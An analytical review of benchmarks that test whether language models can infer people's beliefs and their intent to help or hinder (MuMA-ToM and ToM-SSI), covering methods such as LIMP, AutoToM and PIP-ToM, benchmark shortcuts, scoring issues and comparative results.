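Shi and colleagues also built a method called LIMP (Language model-based Inverse Multi-agent Planning). Like the models for mazes and moving shapes, it uses inverse planning, but with language models instead of a hand-written planner to estimate which behaviour is likely.

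LIMP first turns the video and text into a single account of events. Gemini 1.5 Pro lists each person's actions in the video, writing "grabs some object" when it cannot identify the object. GPT-4o extracts the actions and utterances from the text, combines the two lists and fills in the gaps. For example, if the text is about juice, the unidentified object is probably juice. This step raised the accuracy of the recorded actions from 54.4% to 86.6%. GPT-4o also reconstructs where things were at the start, so if someone takes a carrot out of the fridge, it infers that the carrot was there to begin with.

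GPT-4o next turns each answer option into a hypothesis about what the person in question believes about the world, what her social goal is and what she thinks the other person wants. In the question about Jessica, all three hypotheses state that she knows that there is no beer in the fridge and that Michael wants one. They differ only in whether she wants to help him, hinder him or neither.

LIMP then tests each hypothesis against the person's behaviour, one step at a time. GPT-4o receives the hypothesis, the initial state of the apartment and a record of what both people have done and said so far. It then judges whether the person's next act or utterance is likely or unlikely. LIMP takes the probability that GPT-4o assigns to the answer "likely" and multiplies these numbers together:

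P(H | behaviour) ∝ P(H) × ∏ P(act | history, H) × ∏ P(utterance | history, H)

H is a hypothesis, and ∏ multiplies the probabilities for all the steps. Only the behaviour of the person in question counts as evidence for or against H. The other person's behaviour is part of the history.

Suppose that Jessica walks into the living room and tells Michael that the beer is in the fridge. In this example, which uses invented numbers, GPT-4o gives the walk a probability of 0.7 under every hypothesis, so the walk doesn't affect the comparison. It gives the statement a probability of 0.05 if Jessica wants to help, 0.9 if she wants to hinder and 0.3 if she doesn't care. If the three hypotheses started out equally probable, their probabilities are now 4%, 72% and 24%. Helping is the least likely, which is the answer Gemini missed.

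These ratings substitute for true probabilities. GPT-4o reports probabilities for only the five most likely next tokens, so LIMP cannot calculate how probable Jessica's exact sentence was. She could have named many other places, so each particular lie might be quite improbable even though lying was not. The ratings are good enough for choosing between hypotheses as long as they are higher for the ones that explain her behaviour better.

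### Producing a lie and detecting one

Shi and colleagues argue that a language model can produce a lie to suit a given goal more easily than it can recognise one. To produce a lie for Jessica, the model starts with her goal and her belief that the fridge contains no beer. It then only has to generate a statement that contradicts this belief, such as "the beer is in the fridge".

Jessica would say the same sentence if she were sincere, so the model can't detect the lie from the sentence alone. It must work out from the video what was in the fridge, infer what Jessica believed about it, and then compare her possible motives. LIMP replaces this hard question with several easier ones of the form "If she believed this and wanted that, would she say this?"

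LIMP scored 76.6% overall, with 93.4% on beliefs, 67.7% on social goals and 68.7% on beliefs about goals. It used GPT-4o to rate behaviour, and GPT-4o scored only 50.6% when it answered the questions directly, so the improvement fits the argument. But Shi and colleagues did not separately measure how well GPT-4o produces lies and how well it detects them.

The method also needs a language model that can predict how a hinderer would behave. When Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, rated the behaviour instead of GPT-4o, LIMP scored 33.0% overall and 23.4% on social goals. Llama could not make these predictions, so LIMP had no useful basis for inferring mental states from behaviour.

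The hypotheses must also include the right mental states. BIP-ALM, an earlier method that LIMP builds on, uses a language model for inverse planning too, but considers only one person's goals and beliefs about the world. It scored 33.9%, about the same as guessing, although Shi and colleagues gave it more information about the scenes than they gave LIMP.

### Perception as a cause

The videos are hard to interpret because objects are small and a person's body often hides what the hand is picking up. In one scene, Mary sends Michael to the microwave for a carrot that isn't there. Gemini 1.5 Pro could not determine whether he had found it, and classified Mary as helping on the grounds that she had answered him directly.

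This does not seem to be the main problem, because GPT-4o did little better when it was told what everyone had done. Shi and colleagues gave it the true actions, and it scored 53.2%, which is 2.6 points more than it scored from video frames. The gap between GPT-4o and people was 43 points. LIMP scored 55.3% when they removed inverse planning but kept the rest.

A later experiment suggests that perception matters somewhat more than this. In *AutoToM*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o a written account of each scene, made with LIMP's method for combining video and text, and it scored 63.6%. Its scores were about 17 points higher than with video frames on both beliefs and social goals, but only 4 points higher on beliefs about goals. Neither paper explains why this result is so much better than the other two, though differences in the prompt or the version of GPT-4o could be responsible.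 Based on these experiments, difficulty in seeing what happened accounts for between 3 and 13 of the 43 points. The remaining 30 or more must come from how GPT-4o reasoned about the events.

Perception errors are a more serious problem for LIMP because everything else depends on its account of events. In one scene, Sarah deliberately misleads Michael by telling him there is wine in the bathroom cabinet. Gemini wrongly reported that he took wine out of the cabinet, so LIMP concluded that the wine had been there and that Sarah had told the truth and was helping.

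### Later methods and newer models

Scores have since risen, as three later papers show. Zhang and colleagues tested their own method, AutoToM, alongside general models that were new in early 2025. Qian, Liu and Ji (2026) tested a rule-based method in *UserHarness*. Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026) report the most recent results, for their method PIP-ToM, in *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?*. The table compares scores from the first and last of these papers with those of people and LIMP.

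| | Belief | Social goal | Belief about the other's goal | All | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.9% | 94.4% | 87.1% | 93.5% | Shi and colleagues |
| LIMP with GPT-4o | 93.4% | 67.7% | 68.7% | 76.6% | Shi and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.7% | 53.3% | 62.3% | 63.4% | Zhang and colleagues |
| o3-mini-high | 74.0% | 67.7% | 68.3% | 70.0% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 95.3% | 79.0% | 73.3% | 82.6% | Zhang and colleagues |
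| AutoToM with GPT-4o | 88.3% | 77.0% | 79.0% | 81.4% | Zhang and colleagues |
| GPT-5.4 | 89.7% | 84.7% | 82.0% | 85.4% | Liao and colleagues |
| PDDL-Mind with GPT-4o | 88.7% | 92.0% | 83.3% | 88.0% | Liao and colleagues |
| PIP-ToM with GPT-4o | 96.7% | 84.3% | 96.7% | 92.6% | Liao and colleagues |
| PIP-ToM with GPT-5.4 | 98.0% | 89.0% | 96.7% | 94.6% | Liao and colleagues |

General models have closed most of the gap with people. Gemini 1.5 Pro was 37 points behind in 2024, and GPT-5.4, no longer OpenAI's newest model, was 8 points behind. Training models to reason at length before answering seems to have helped. On the same written accounts of the scenes, the ordinary version of Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 55.3% and the version trained to reason scored 82.6%. But DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, did no better than GPT-4o.

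Specialised methods have reached the human score. The remaining differences of a point or two mean little, because the human average comes from only 270 answers.

AutoToM generalises LIMP. LIMP always considers the same three mental states, whereas AutoToM chooses which ones to include for each question. It starts with a simple model of the person and calculates how uncertain the answer is. It then adds a goal, a belief, an observation or a belief about another person's mind if this reduces the uncertainty enough to justify the extra computation. If the answer is still too uncertain, it also considers earlier events.

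An experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows how much MuMA-ToM depends on the last of these additions. When they restricted AutoToM to a fixed model of a single person with goals and beliefs about the world, its score on MuMA-ToM fell from 81.4% to 50.8%. The same restriction lowered its score by less than one point on MMToM-QA, where each scene has only one person.

Another method that builds on inverse planning, in *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025), performed about as well as LIMP on MuMA-ToM.

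PIP-ToM keeps a separate record of what each person has seen, heard, said and done. It then checks which records bear on each possible answer and adjusts the likelihoods from inverse planning accordingly. When Jessica tells someone where to look, PIP-ToM treats her words as evidence of what the listener may now believe. It also compares her words with what she herself believes, which gives evidence of her intention.

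Liao and colleagues tested PIP-ToM with GPT-4o, removing one part at a time. Removing the separate records hardly changed its score on social goals, but removing the step that matches evidence to possible answers lowered the score from 84.3% to 67.7%. The hard part of these questions is therefore relating what a speaker says to what she believes, much more than keeping track of who saw what.

The matching step also made up for the weakness of smaller models. With Qwen3-VL-8B, a small vision-language model, AutoToM scored 37.8% and PIP-ToM 85.1%.

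### Rules that solve the test

*UserHarness* casts doubt on what these high scores measure. Qian and colleagues used only text. Their method translates a story into a list of facts, updates each person's beliefs according to fixed rules and rejects any answer that contradicts the result. This raised GPT-5.4's score from 75.7% to 95.9%. When they replaced the language model with hand-written rules, even for reading the story, the system scored 93.7%, as well as people did.

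Qian and colleagues refined the rules by looking at the test questions but not the answers. The rules can therefore exploit regularities in how Shi and colleagues' program generates scenes and phrases questions, and would be of little use on stories written another way.

The central rule for social goals is that the speaker was helping if her message led the listener to the object and hindering if it led him away. The rule is reversed for questions about the least likely goal.

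In ordinary life, this rule would classify anyone who gave wrong directions in good faith as hindering. It works in MuMA-ToM because the questions state that the speaker knew what was in the place she named, which rules out failed help. A model can therefore answer the benchmark's questions about social goals in conversations without distinguishing failed help from deliberate hindrance, a distinction the 2024 models often got wrong.

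The question about Sarah and the book has a similar weakness. One option mentions that she moved the book to the coffee table, and two of the three are self-contradictory, so a careful reader could choose the right one without seeing the scene.

This makes the 2024 failures more striking, since those models did not apply even a simple rule consistently. It also makes later successes less informative, because a model that scores 95% may understand why people mislead one another, or may have learned only to check whether the object was where the speaker said it was.

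### Whether hindering is still the weak point

The later papers report scores by type of question but do not separate helping from hindering. GPT-5.4 answered 46 of the 300 questions on social goals wrongly. If half of those questions concerned hindering, it answered at least 69% of the hindering questions correctly, even if all 46 errors were among them. GPT-5.4 therefore does not show the 2024 models' near-total confusion about hindering, at least on this test.

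It is less clear whether some weakness on social goals remains. They are still PIP-ToM's worst type of question. With GPT-5.4, it scores about 5 points below people on social goals, but only 1 point below them on beliefs and well above them on beliefs about goals. Qian and colleagues also found that errors on social goals persisted, although they sorted the questions into types differently. But GPT-5.4 on its own did slightly worse on beliefs about goals than on social goals, and social goals were the best type for PDDL-Mind, which translates stories into a formal planning language.

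Some of the remaining errors may have more to do with how the questions are worded than with the motives involved. Liao and colleagues examined 30 questions on social goals that PIP-ToM answered correctly with its separate records but incorrectly without them. In 12 of these, the version without the records chose the answer that matched what had happened in the scene, although the question asked for the least likely answer. A fairer test of hindering would ask the same question about the same scene in both forms, most likely and least likely.

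GPT-5.4's scores also depend on how researchers present the test. It scored 85.4% in Liao and colleagues' experiment and 75.7% in Qian and colleagues'. When Qian and colleagues told it to keep a written record of everyone's observations, beliefs and goals, its score dropped to 64.8%. This variation is larger than the gap between GPT-5.4 and people.

### Two people, one attitude

The survey *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that MuMA-ToM covers only two agents and three social goals. Shi and colleagues mention the same limits and say they want to add real videos and scenes with more people.

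The people in the scenes also behave more simply than real people. A hinderer who speaks always contradicts what she believes. She never says she doesn't know, gives a vague answer or tells a truth she expects the other person to misunderstand. At the bus stop, Ruth hindered Owen by keeping quiet, but everyone in MuMA-ToM answers when asked. A model can do well on the benchmark without recognising any of these subtler ways of hindering.

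With only two people in a scene, neither can have a mixed attitude, helping one person while hindering another. The outcome of an act also has a single meaning, since John either finds the beer or doesn't. If Kevin were in the room and wanted the same beer, Mary's answer could both help John and hinder Kevin. A rule based only on whether the listener found the beer would then not be enough to determine what she was trying to do.

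## An agent who helps one and blocks another: the design of ToM-SSI

ToM-SSI adds a third agent, so one agent can help another and hinder the third. Bortoletto and colleagues present it as the first benchmark for such mixed settings. The hunters in Shum and colleagues' experiment could also side with one agent against another, but only to earn more points for themselves. In ToM-SSI, an agent may simply want another agent not to learn something.

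### Seeing everyone, hearing only neighbours

Three or four agents stand on a grid, each in its own cell. There are four pieces of information, and each agent starts with some of them. In one scene the agents are graphic designers in a studio, and the pieces are "Feedback Loop", "Color Scheme", "Font Choice" and "Design Concept". These are only labels, with no further content. By default, every agent wants to learn the pieces it lacks and to tell the others the pieces they lack.

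The agents can see where everyone is, how everyone moves and what everyone knew at the start, but not what the others have learned since. A message reaches only the eight cells around the speaker, so an agent who sees two others talking farther away has to work out what they probably told each other.

The tested model gets the grid as an image or as a table made of text characters. It also gets a list of who knows what, the attitude of the agent it will be asked about, and a short event, such as a message or a step to the left.

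Most of these rules resemble those of SymmToM, an environment in which AI agents learn by trial and error. *Symmetric Machine Theory of Mind* (Sclar, Neubig and Bisk, 2022) describes three or four agents on a grid. They all had perfect sight and the same short range of hearing, and each knew what the others knew at the start. The agents earned reward for hearing something new and for telling somebody something new, and they could pass on what they had heard from others. An agent that had collected every piece of information could step on its own "recharge base" for a large reward. It then forgot everything it had learned from others, so there was always more to find out.

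A neural network that received a correct list of what everyone knew earned on average 127% more than one with no list and no memory of earlier turns. Sclar and colleagues also built networks that estimated the list themselves. One of these filled in conversations it could not hear by assuming that each speaker had said whatever the fewest listeners knew. That assumption is sensible for a cooperative speaker, but it would be badly wrong for one who wanted to keep the listeners ignorant.

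Sclar and colleagues wrote that SymmToM could easily be extended to competition, but they studied a collaborative task. Bortoletto and colleagues took their small grid layouts from this line of work, and three of their five tasks closely resemble situations Sclar and colleagues set up by hand to probe their agents. Bortoletto and colleagues turned the game into questions for an onlooker and added agents who obstruct others.

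### The five tasks

The simplest task is about one agent who may or may not have heard a message. Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dev are the four designers in the studio (the names replace ToM-SSI's codes, such as A2). Ana knows Color Scheme and Design Concept. Ben, in the next cell, says "Feedback Loop". The question is whom Ana will approach next.

Bortoletto et al. score each of Ana's colleagues by adding the number of pieces of information Ana could learn from that person to the number she could teach them, regardless of distance.

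| Colleague | Knew at the start | Score if Ana heard Ben | Score if she did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | Feedback Loop, Design Concept | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Cleo | Font Choice, Design Concept | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Dev | Feedback Loop, Color Scheme, Font Choice | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 + 1 = 3 |

Ana did hear him, so she will go to Cleo. A model that doesn't account for her and Ben being neighbours will predict that she goes to Dev.

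In the second movement task, the agent watches a conversation that she cannot hear. In one scene, a newsroom reporter who knows all four pieces sees two colleagues talking, each of whom has the piece the other lacks. Since both are cooperative, she should conclude that they have exchanged pieces and now know everything. The only person worth approaching is then the fourth reporter, who is still missing the photograph. The model needs a second-order belief because the reporter's next move depends on what she thinks her colleagues now know.

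The third task adds uncertainty and has only three agents. The first agent tells the second agent one of the two pieces of information that the second is missing. The second agent then walks over to the third, who saw the conversation but was too far away to hear it. The third agent will want to pass on one of the two pieces but cannot tell which one the second agent has just learned, so either piece counts as a correct answer.

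The obstructive task reuses these scenes and changes only the attitude of the third agent, who now wants nobody to learn anything new, so she is most likely to say the one piece everyone already knows. Hindering is much narrower here than in MuMA-ToM, where hinderers give false directions. Agents in ToM-SSI can only communicate pieces they have, so they can't lie. They also can't keep quiet as Ruth did at the bus stop, because every answer option has them say something.

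In the mixed task, the speaker wants one agent, her ally, to learn new information and doesn't want another, her rival, to learn any. The three stand in a line, with a gap between the ally and the rival. The rival then steps into the gap:

| Before the move | After the move |
|---|---|
| Speaker | Speaker |
| Ally | Ally |
| (empty) | Rival |
| Rival | (empty) |

The rival is now next to the ally but still cannot hear the speaker. Only the ally hears what the speaker says, and the ally can relay it to the rival. The prompt gives the ally no grudge against the rival, so by default the ally will share any information the rival lacks.

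### Three questions and a strict score

Each scene has a percept question, a belief question and an intention question. Each task has 400 scenes, which makes 6,000 questions across all tasks. There is no question about desires because the prompt already describes them.

The strict score credits a scene only if the model answers all three questions correctly. Bortoletto and colleagues use the percept question to check the belief question, and the belief question to check the intention question. Without these checks, a model that misread the grid could still pick the right message by luck. Most of the models they tested had far lower strict scores than people.

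Guessing rarely succeeds under such a rule, but the chance level differs between tasks. In the mixed task, the percept question has two options and the belief and intention questions have four each, so a guesser would pass 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/4 of the scenes, or about 3%. In the third task, a guesser would pass 12.5% of the scenes if either of the two missing pieces is accepted for both belief and intention, as the task's description implies. In the obstructive task, where only the belief question has two acceptable answers, the figure is about 6%. A low score in the mixed task and a somewhat higher one in the third task may therefore reflect the same level of skill.

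The strict score also cannot show that a model reasoned from one step to the next. Each question comes in a separate prompt, so the model may answer all three correctly without using the percept to infer the belief, or the belief to infer the intention.

### Attitudes as operations on sets

Bortoletto and colleagues also define what an agent will say as a set of pieces. Let S be what the speaker knows, A what she believes her ally knows, and R what she believes her rival knows. The minus sign removes from the first set everything in the second, and ∩ keeps only what two sets have in common.

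| Attitude | What the speaker will say | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | S − A | Something the ally lacks |
| Obstructive | S ∩ R | Something the rival already has |
| Mixed | (S − A) ∩ R | Something the ally lacks and the rival already has |

The mixed rule is the overlap of the other two. In the paper it appears as (S − A) ∩ (S ∩ R), which simplifies to (S − A) ∩ R because S − A contains only things that the speaker knows. The sets A and R contain what the speaker believes her colleagues know. These beliefs could be out of date if the colleagues have talked out of earshot, but in the mixed task nobody speaks before she does, so her beliefs are accurate.

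### At the art gallery

In one mixed scene, three artists show their work at the opening of a local gallery. The speaker knows all four pieces of information: Material Source, Art Piece Title, Technique Explanation and Inspiration Story. Her ally knows Technique and Inspiration, and her rival knows those two and Title. The rival moves one cell down, next to the ally.

The percept question for such a scene is whether the ally and the rival can now communicate, and they can. The belief question is what the speaker thinks her rival is missing, and the answer is Material Source. The intention question is what she will say.

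| Piece | Does the ally know it? | Does the rival know it? | If the speaker says it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material Source | No | No | The ally learns it and can pass it on to the rival |
| Art Piece Title | No | Yes | The ally learns it and the rival gains nothing |
| Technique Explanation | Yes | Yes | Nobody learns anything |
| Inspiration Story | Yes | Yes | Nobody learns anything |

In set terms, S − A contains Material Source and Title. Of these, only Title is also in R, so she will say Title.

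The wrong options are well chosen because they reveal different mistakes. A model that picks Material Source has accounted for the ally but has either ignored the rival or failed to infer that the information will reach the rival. One that picks Technique or Inspiration has treated the speaker as hostile to everyone. Knowing what the rival lacks rules out only one of the four options, so it is not enough to find the answer.

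### Does the answer depend on the relay?

Bortoletto and colleagues give two different rules for who can hear whom. The prompt limits hearing to the eight neighbouring cells. But a formula in the paper lets an agent at (x, y) hear a speaker at (x′, y′) whenever

1 ≤ |x − x′| + |y − y′| ≤ 2

This sum is the number of steps between the two along rows and columns. It covers the eight neighbouring cells and the four cells two steps away in a straight line.

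In the mixed task, the rival ends up in one of those four extra cells. Under the formula, he would hear the speaker directly, and she would have to avoid Material Source even if her ally said nothing. The ally and the rival would already have been within earshot of each other before the move, so the rival's step towards the ally would make no difference. The formula is therefore probably a mistake. The models and human participants saw the prompt, where the rival can learn the message only through the ally.

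Even under the prompt's rule, a model can find the answer without reasoning about the relay. The shortcut "say what the ally lacks and the rival has" gives Title without using the grid, movement or a prediction of the ally's next action. A model that treats the rival as overhearing everything will also choose Title. For a model that treats him as unable to receive any information, Title and Material Source are equally good, and it may still pick Title.

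None of the three questions is about whether the ally will pass the message on. The prompt might even suggest that she won't, since it includes the line that, apart from the listed events, "no other movement or communication happens". This is presumably meant to rule out unseen conversations before the question, but a literal reader could take it to rule out the relay too.

The relay would matter if the ally needed Material Source slightly more than Title. If the rival stayed on the far side of the gallery for the rest of the evening, the speaker should tell her ally Material Source. If he moved next to the ally, she should switch to Title. A model that always applied the same rule to the lists would get one of these two scenes wrong. Another pair of scenes could keep everyone in place and vary whether the ally likes the rival. If the ally disliked him too, the speaker could safely tell her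 Material Source because she wouldn't pass it on to him.

### One problem in 400 versions

A program makes all 400 mixed scenes from one small template, the line of three agents and a gap. It enlarges the grid by up to three cells and rotates, mirrors or transposes it. It also shuffles the agents' codes and the pieces of information, and chooses one of 121 social contexts, most of which GPT-4o wrote and three people checked. So the gallery may become a technology conference, and the step down may become a step to the left.

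These changes make it hard to succeed by remembering a particular scene or favouring a particular letter, but they don't change the underlying problem. Bortoletto and colleagues pair each template with the agents' starting knowledge, and in both the conference and gallery scenes the speaker knows four pieces, the rival three and the ally two.

This pattern allows an even cruder shortcut than the set rule. Title is in two of the three lists of starting knowledge, Material Source is in one, and Technique and Inspiration are in all three. A model could answer correctly by choosing the piece that is in exactly two lists, without knowing who likes whom. The same shortcut works for the conference.

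The percept questions in the mixed task also all depend on the same fact, because the rival always ends up beside the ally. The right answer varies between yes and no only because the wording changes. The program can ask whether a statement is true or false, and can put a "not" inside the statement, so some errors may come from the double negative.

Psychologists have found such problems in their own tests. Quesque and Rossetti (2020), in *What Do Theory-of-Mind Tasks Actually Measure?*, concluded that most of the classic tests they examined do not require anyone to represent another person's mental state. They proposed two criteria for a valid test: it must require people to distinguish between different minds, and it must be impossible to pass using simpler processes alone. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) applies the same criteria to language models.

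Bortoletto and colleagues believe their tasks meet both criteria, because a model has to combine the grid, the events and what each agent knows. This is a fair description of the two movement tasks. In the newsroom, for example, the model must work out what someone who could not hear a conversation thinks the two people in it now know. The description is less convincing for the mixed task. Its belief question asks what the speaker thinks her rival lacks, but everyone's starting knowledge is public and nobody has spoken since, so a model can read the answer off the rival's list and ignore the speaker.

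As with the rules that solve MuMA-ToM, these shortcuts cast more doubt on high scores than on low ones.

### A mixture without a conflict

The speaker at the gallery never has to choose between helping her ally and hindering her rival. If she weighs their gains as Ruth weighed Kate's and Owen's, Title is worth 1 to her and every other piece of information is worth 0. Title remains her best choice however strongly she feels about either of them, because only the ally learns anything from it.

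Real mixed attitudes often involve harder choices. If the ally lacked only Material Source, the speaker could not help her without risking that the rival would find out too. The set (S − A) ∩ R would then be empty, and the rule would not select anything for the speaker to share. To predict her choice, an onlooker would have to know whether she cared more about helping her ally or hindering her rival.

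The rest of the group is also as simple as possible. Only the speaker's attitude departs from the default, and the prompt describes it in full. Of the 729 possible patterns of help and hindrance among three agents, the mixed task uses only one, apart from swapping the agents' codes. In that pattern, the speaker hinders the rival, and the other five social goals are all to help.

### What the mixed task can be compared with

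The best comparison in ToM-SSI is between the third task and the obstructive one. Both use the same scene, event and first two questions, but the agent's attitude changes. If a model predicts the message correctly for a cooperative agent but not for an obstructive one, the change in attitude is probably the cause, although the number of acceptable answers also changes.

The mixed task has no such counterpart. Its layout differs from those of the other four tasks. Its event is a step, whereas agents in the third and fourth tasks both speak and move, and its speaker addresses an ally who may relay the message. Any of these differences could explain a lower score. To test whether the mixture itself is hard, researchers would need to run the gallery scene three times, with a speaker who likes both of the others, one who dislikes both and one who likes only one of them. The cooperative speaker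 should choose Material Source, which both of the others lack, and the obstructive speaker should choose Technique or Inspiration. Bortoletto and colleagues have published their code and data, so this comparison would not need a new benchmark.

The ToM-SSI paper also suggests extending the scenes to several groups whose members share goals. The speaker might then have two allies and two rivals, and would have to consider which of her allies talk to the other side. Another gap the paper mentions is exploitation, where one agent uses another's effort or resources for its own gain. An exploiter may help someone for as long as that person is useful, so an onlooker could no longer treat the exploiter's attitude as fixed.

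## What models got right and wrong on ToM-SSI

Bortoletto and colleagues tested 17 models from 2024 and 2025. Thirteen received the grid as an image and 16 received it as text characters. Twenty people saw the images and answered 45 questions each, which gives 60 human answers for each question type in each task.

The strict score requires a right answer to all three questions about a scene. People scored between 73% and 85%, while models that received images mostly stayed below 30%. The best models did much better with text, and one of them came close to the human score on the mixed task. The table shows strict scores for a selection of models. Models predict whom an agent will approach in the two movement tasks and what she will say in the three speaking tasks.

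| | Movement: one message | Movement: unheard conversation | Speaking: cooperative | Speaking: obstructive | Speaking: mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (images) | 85.0% | 78.3% | 83.3% | 81.7% | 73.3% |
| o4-mini (images) | 8.8% | 4.0% | 32.8% | 25.5% | 25.5% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B (images) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 41.5% | 23.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (images) | 6.2% | 3.5% | 18.2% | 18.8% | 11.8% |
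| GPT-4o (images) | 9.5% | 1.0% | 25.8% | 22.2% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (text) | 42.5% | 13.2% | 61.8% | 61.3% | 71.8% |
| GPT-4o (text) | 39.8% | 11.2% | 58.5% | 45.8% | 51.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (text) | 34.5% | 24.8% | 10.2% | 9.0% | 17.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku (text) | 16.5% | 2.5% | 7.8% | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| Guessing | 4% | 4% | 12.5% | 6% | 3% |

People also did worst on the mixed task. With only 60 answers per question, each human score has a margin of error of roughly ten points either way, so this result may be due to chance.

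### Who is standing next to whom

Most of the models that received images lost their points on the percept question, a yes/no question about who can hear or talk to whom. In the obstructive task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 99.8% of the belief questions and 97.8% of the intention questions correctly, but only 18.8% of the percept questions. Its strict score was also 18.8%. OpenAI's o4-mini, one of the few models in the test trained to reason at length before answering, was about as good as people at predicting what the speaker would say. It scored 95.5% on the cooperative speaking task (people scored 86.7%), 86.8% on the obstructive one (people, 81.7%) and 74.2% on the mixed one (people, 73.3%). Its strict scores were low because it got only a third of the percept questions in these tasks right.

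Bortoletto and colleagues stress that accuracy falls when models must answer both the percept and belief questions correctly, rather than the percept question alone, and falls again when they must answer all three. The scoring method accounts for some of the fall, since each step adds a condition and the score can never rise. But they are right that failures on the percept question limit the scores at both later steps.

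Images made the percept question much harder for the leading models. In the movement task with one message, GPT-4o scored 98.0% with text and 14.2% with images. Bortoletto and colleagues read its answers and found that it often invented a coordinate system for the grid. The system changed from one scene to the next, and GPT-4o often put agents in the wrong place even within a single scene. The much smaller Qwen2-VL 7B did better with images, scoring 84.5%, compared with 35.8% with text.

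A score of 14% on a yes/no question is odd, because random guessing would give 50%. It has two likely explanations, and Bortoletto and colleagues discuss neither.

One reason for the low scores is that the mistakes all point in the same direction. The two agents in the percept question can hear each other in every scene, and only the wording decides whether the correct answer is yes or no. A model that places the agents too far apart to hear each other will therefore get every version wrong. When a model misreads their positions on a grid with 25 or more cells, it will usually place them too far apart, which pushes the score towards zero.

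Something similar seems to have happened with text. In the cooperative and obstructive speaking tasks, the speaker's and listener's cells touch only at a corner, while in the other tasks the relevant cells share an edge. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered between 69% and 73% of the percept questions correctly when the cells shared an edge, but only 11.2% when they shared a corner. GPT-4o mini fell from around 60% to 16.0%. The prompt includes the rule that diagonal neighbours can hear each other, but these models may have overlooked it. The next event, in which the listener walks away, may also have misled them.

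The other explanation is that the scoring program failed to recognise some answers. The clearest case is Gemini 2.5 Flash. With text, it scored 2.0% on the belief questions in the mixed task, where guessing gives 25% and the older Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 99.8%. It is hard to believe that the newer model could not read the answer off the rival's list. ToM-SSI's prompt requires models to put their final answer between two tags, and a response that omits the tags, or stops before reaching them, might count as wrong whatever it contains. One response printed in the paper, from Llama 3.2 11B, gives its answer outside the tags. MedVision's *LLM-judge output parsing* describes the same problem in another benchmark, whose strict program counts a correct measurement as a miss if the model leaves out the tags.

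The conclusion that Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers went unread is an inference, but it is strong enough that the model's scores should not count as evidence about theory of mind. GPT-4o's results on the mixed task with images are harder to interpret. It got all of the belief questions right, but none of the 400 percept questions and none of the intention questions. Either explanation, or both together, could account for this.

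For questions about attitude, the intention scores are therefore a better guide than the strict ones.

### The same scene with a different attitude

The cooperative and obstructive speaking tasks differ only in the speaker's attitude and the message that follows from it. Every model has the same percept and belief scores in both tasks, to the last decimal, so Bortoletto and colleagues probably asked the shared questions only once.

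With text, GPT-4o's intention score fell from 97.2% in the cooperative task to 74.2% in the obstructive one, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's fell from 76.5% to 23.5%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score barely changed.

However, the cooperative task is easier to guess. Two of its four options count as right, so chance is 50%, while the obstructive task has one right option in four, so chance is 25%. Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model, was apparently guessing on both tasks, with scores of 51.0% and 27.0%, yet its 24-point drop was about the same as GPT-4o's.

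A simple adjustment makes the two tasks comparable. It subtracts the chance level from the score and divides the result by the difference between 100% and the chance level, so guessing gives 0 and a perfect score gives 100:

adjusted score = 100 × (score − chance level) / (100 − chance level)

| | Cooperative | Obstructive | Cooperative, adjusted | Obstructive, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (images) | 86.7% | 81.7% | 73 | 76 |
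| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.5% | 95.2% | 91 | 94 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 86.5% | 76.2% | 73 | 68 |
| GPT-4o | 97.2% | 74.2% | 94 | 66 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 76.5% | 23.5% | 53 | −2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 57.2% | 10.0% | 14 | −20 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 52.2% | 50.5% | 4 | 34 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 51.0% | 27.0% | 2 | 3 |

After the adjustment, people and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly better with an obstructive speaker, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did only slightly worse. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku still did much worse. Qwen2-VL 72B scored close to chance with a friendly speaker and clearly above chance with a hostile one.

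The two scores also help show whether a model's answers depended on the speaker's attitude. No answer is right in both tasks, because the friendly speaker says something the listener doesn't know and the hostile one says something everybody knows. If a model gave the same answers in both tasks, its scores could add up to at most 100%. GPT-4o's add up to 171%, so it must have changed its answer in at least 71% of the scenes. Claude 3.5 Haiku's add up to exactly 100%, so it may have predicted the same message whether the speaker was friendly or hostile, although its 23.5% in the obstructive task is also about what it would have got by guessing.

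The attitude seems to cause errors only for some models, and for GPT-4o only in one format. With images, GPT-4o scored 90.2% and 86.2%, or 80 and 82 after the adjustment. Changing the attitude also changes what a model has to look for in the lists, from a piece that somebody lacks to a piece that everybody has. That may be harder for some models for reasons unrelated to hostility.

### Worse than guessing

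In the mixed task with text input, several models answered the belief question almost perfectly but scored far below chance (25%) on the intention question.

| Text | Percept | Belief | Intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.5% | 100.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4o | 93.2% | 99.8% | 55.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 54.5% | 100.0% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.0% | 99.8% | 6.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 41.5% | 99.8% | 6.2% |
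| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 72.8% | 100.0% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 52.2% | 100.0% | 3.2% |
| Guessing | 50% | 25% | 25% |

Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 17 of 400 questions correctly, whereas guessing would get about 100 right and rarely fewer than 80. A model that didn't understand the question would spread its answers over the four options and score near 25%, as Mistral 7B and the three smallest Llama models did. Haiku's much lower score means that something in its reasoning consistently leads it to a wrong answer. It is unlikely that the scoring program failed to read the answers, since it had no trouble with these models' answers to the belief questions.

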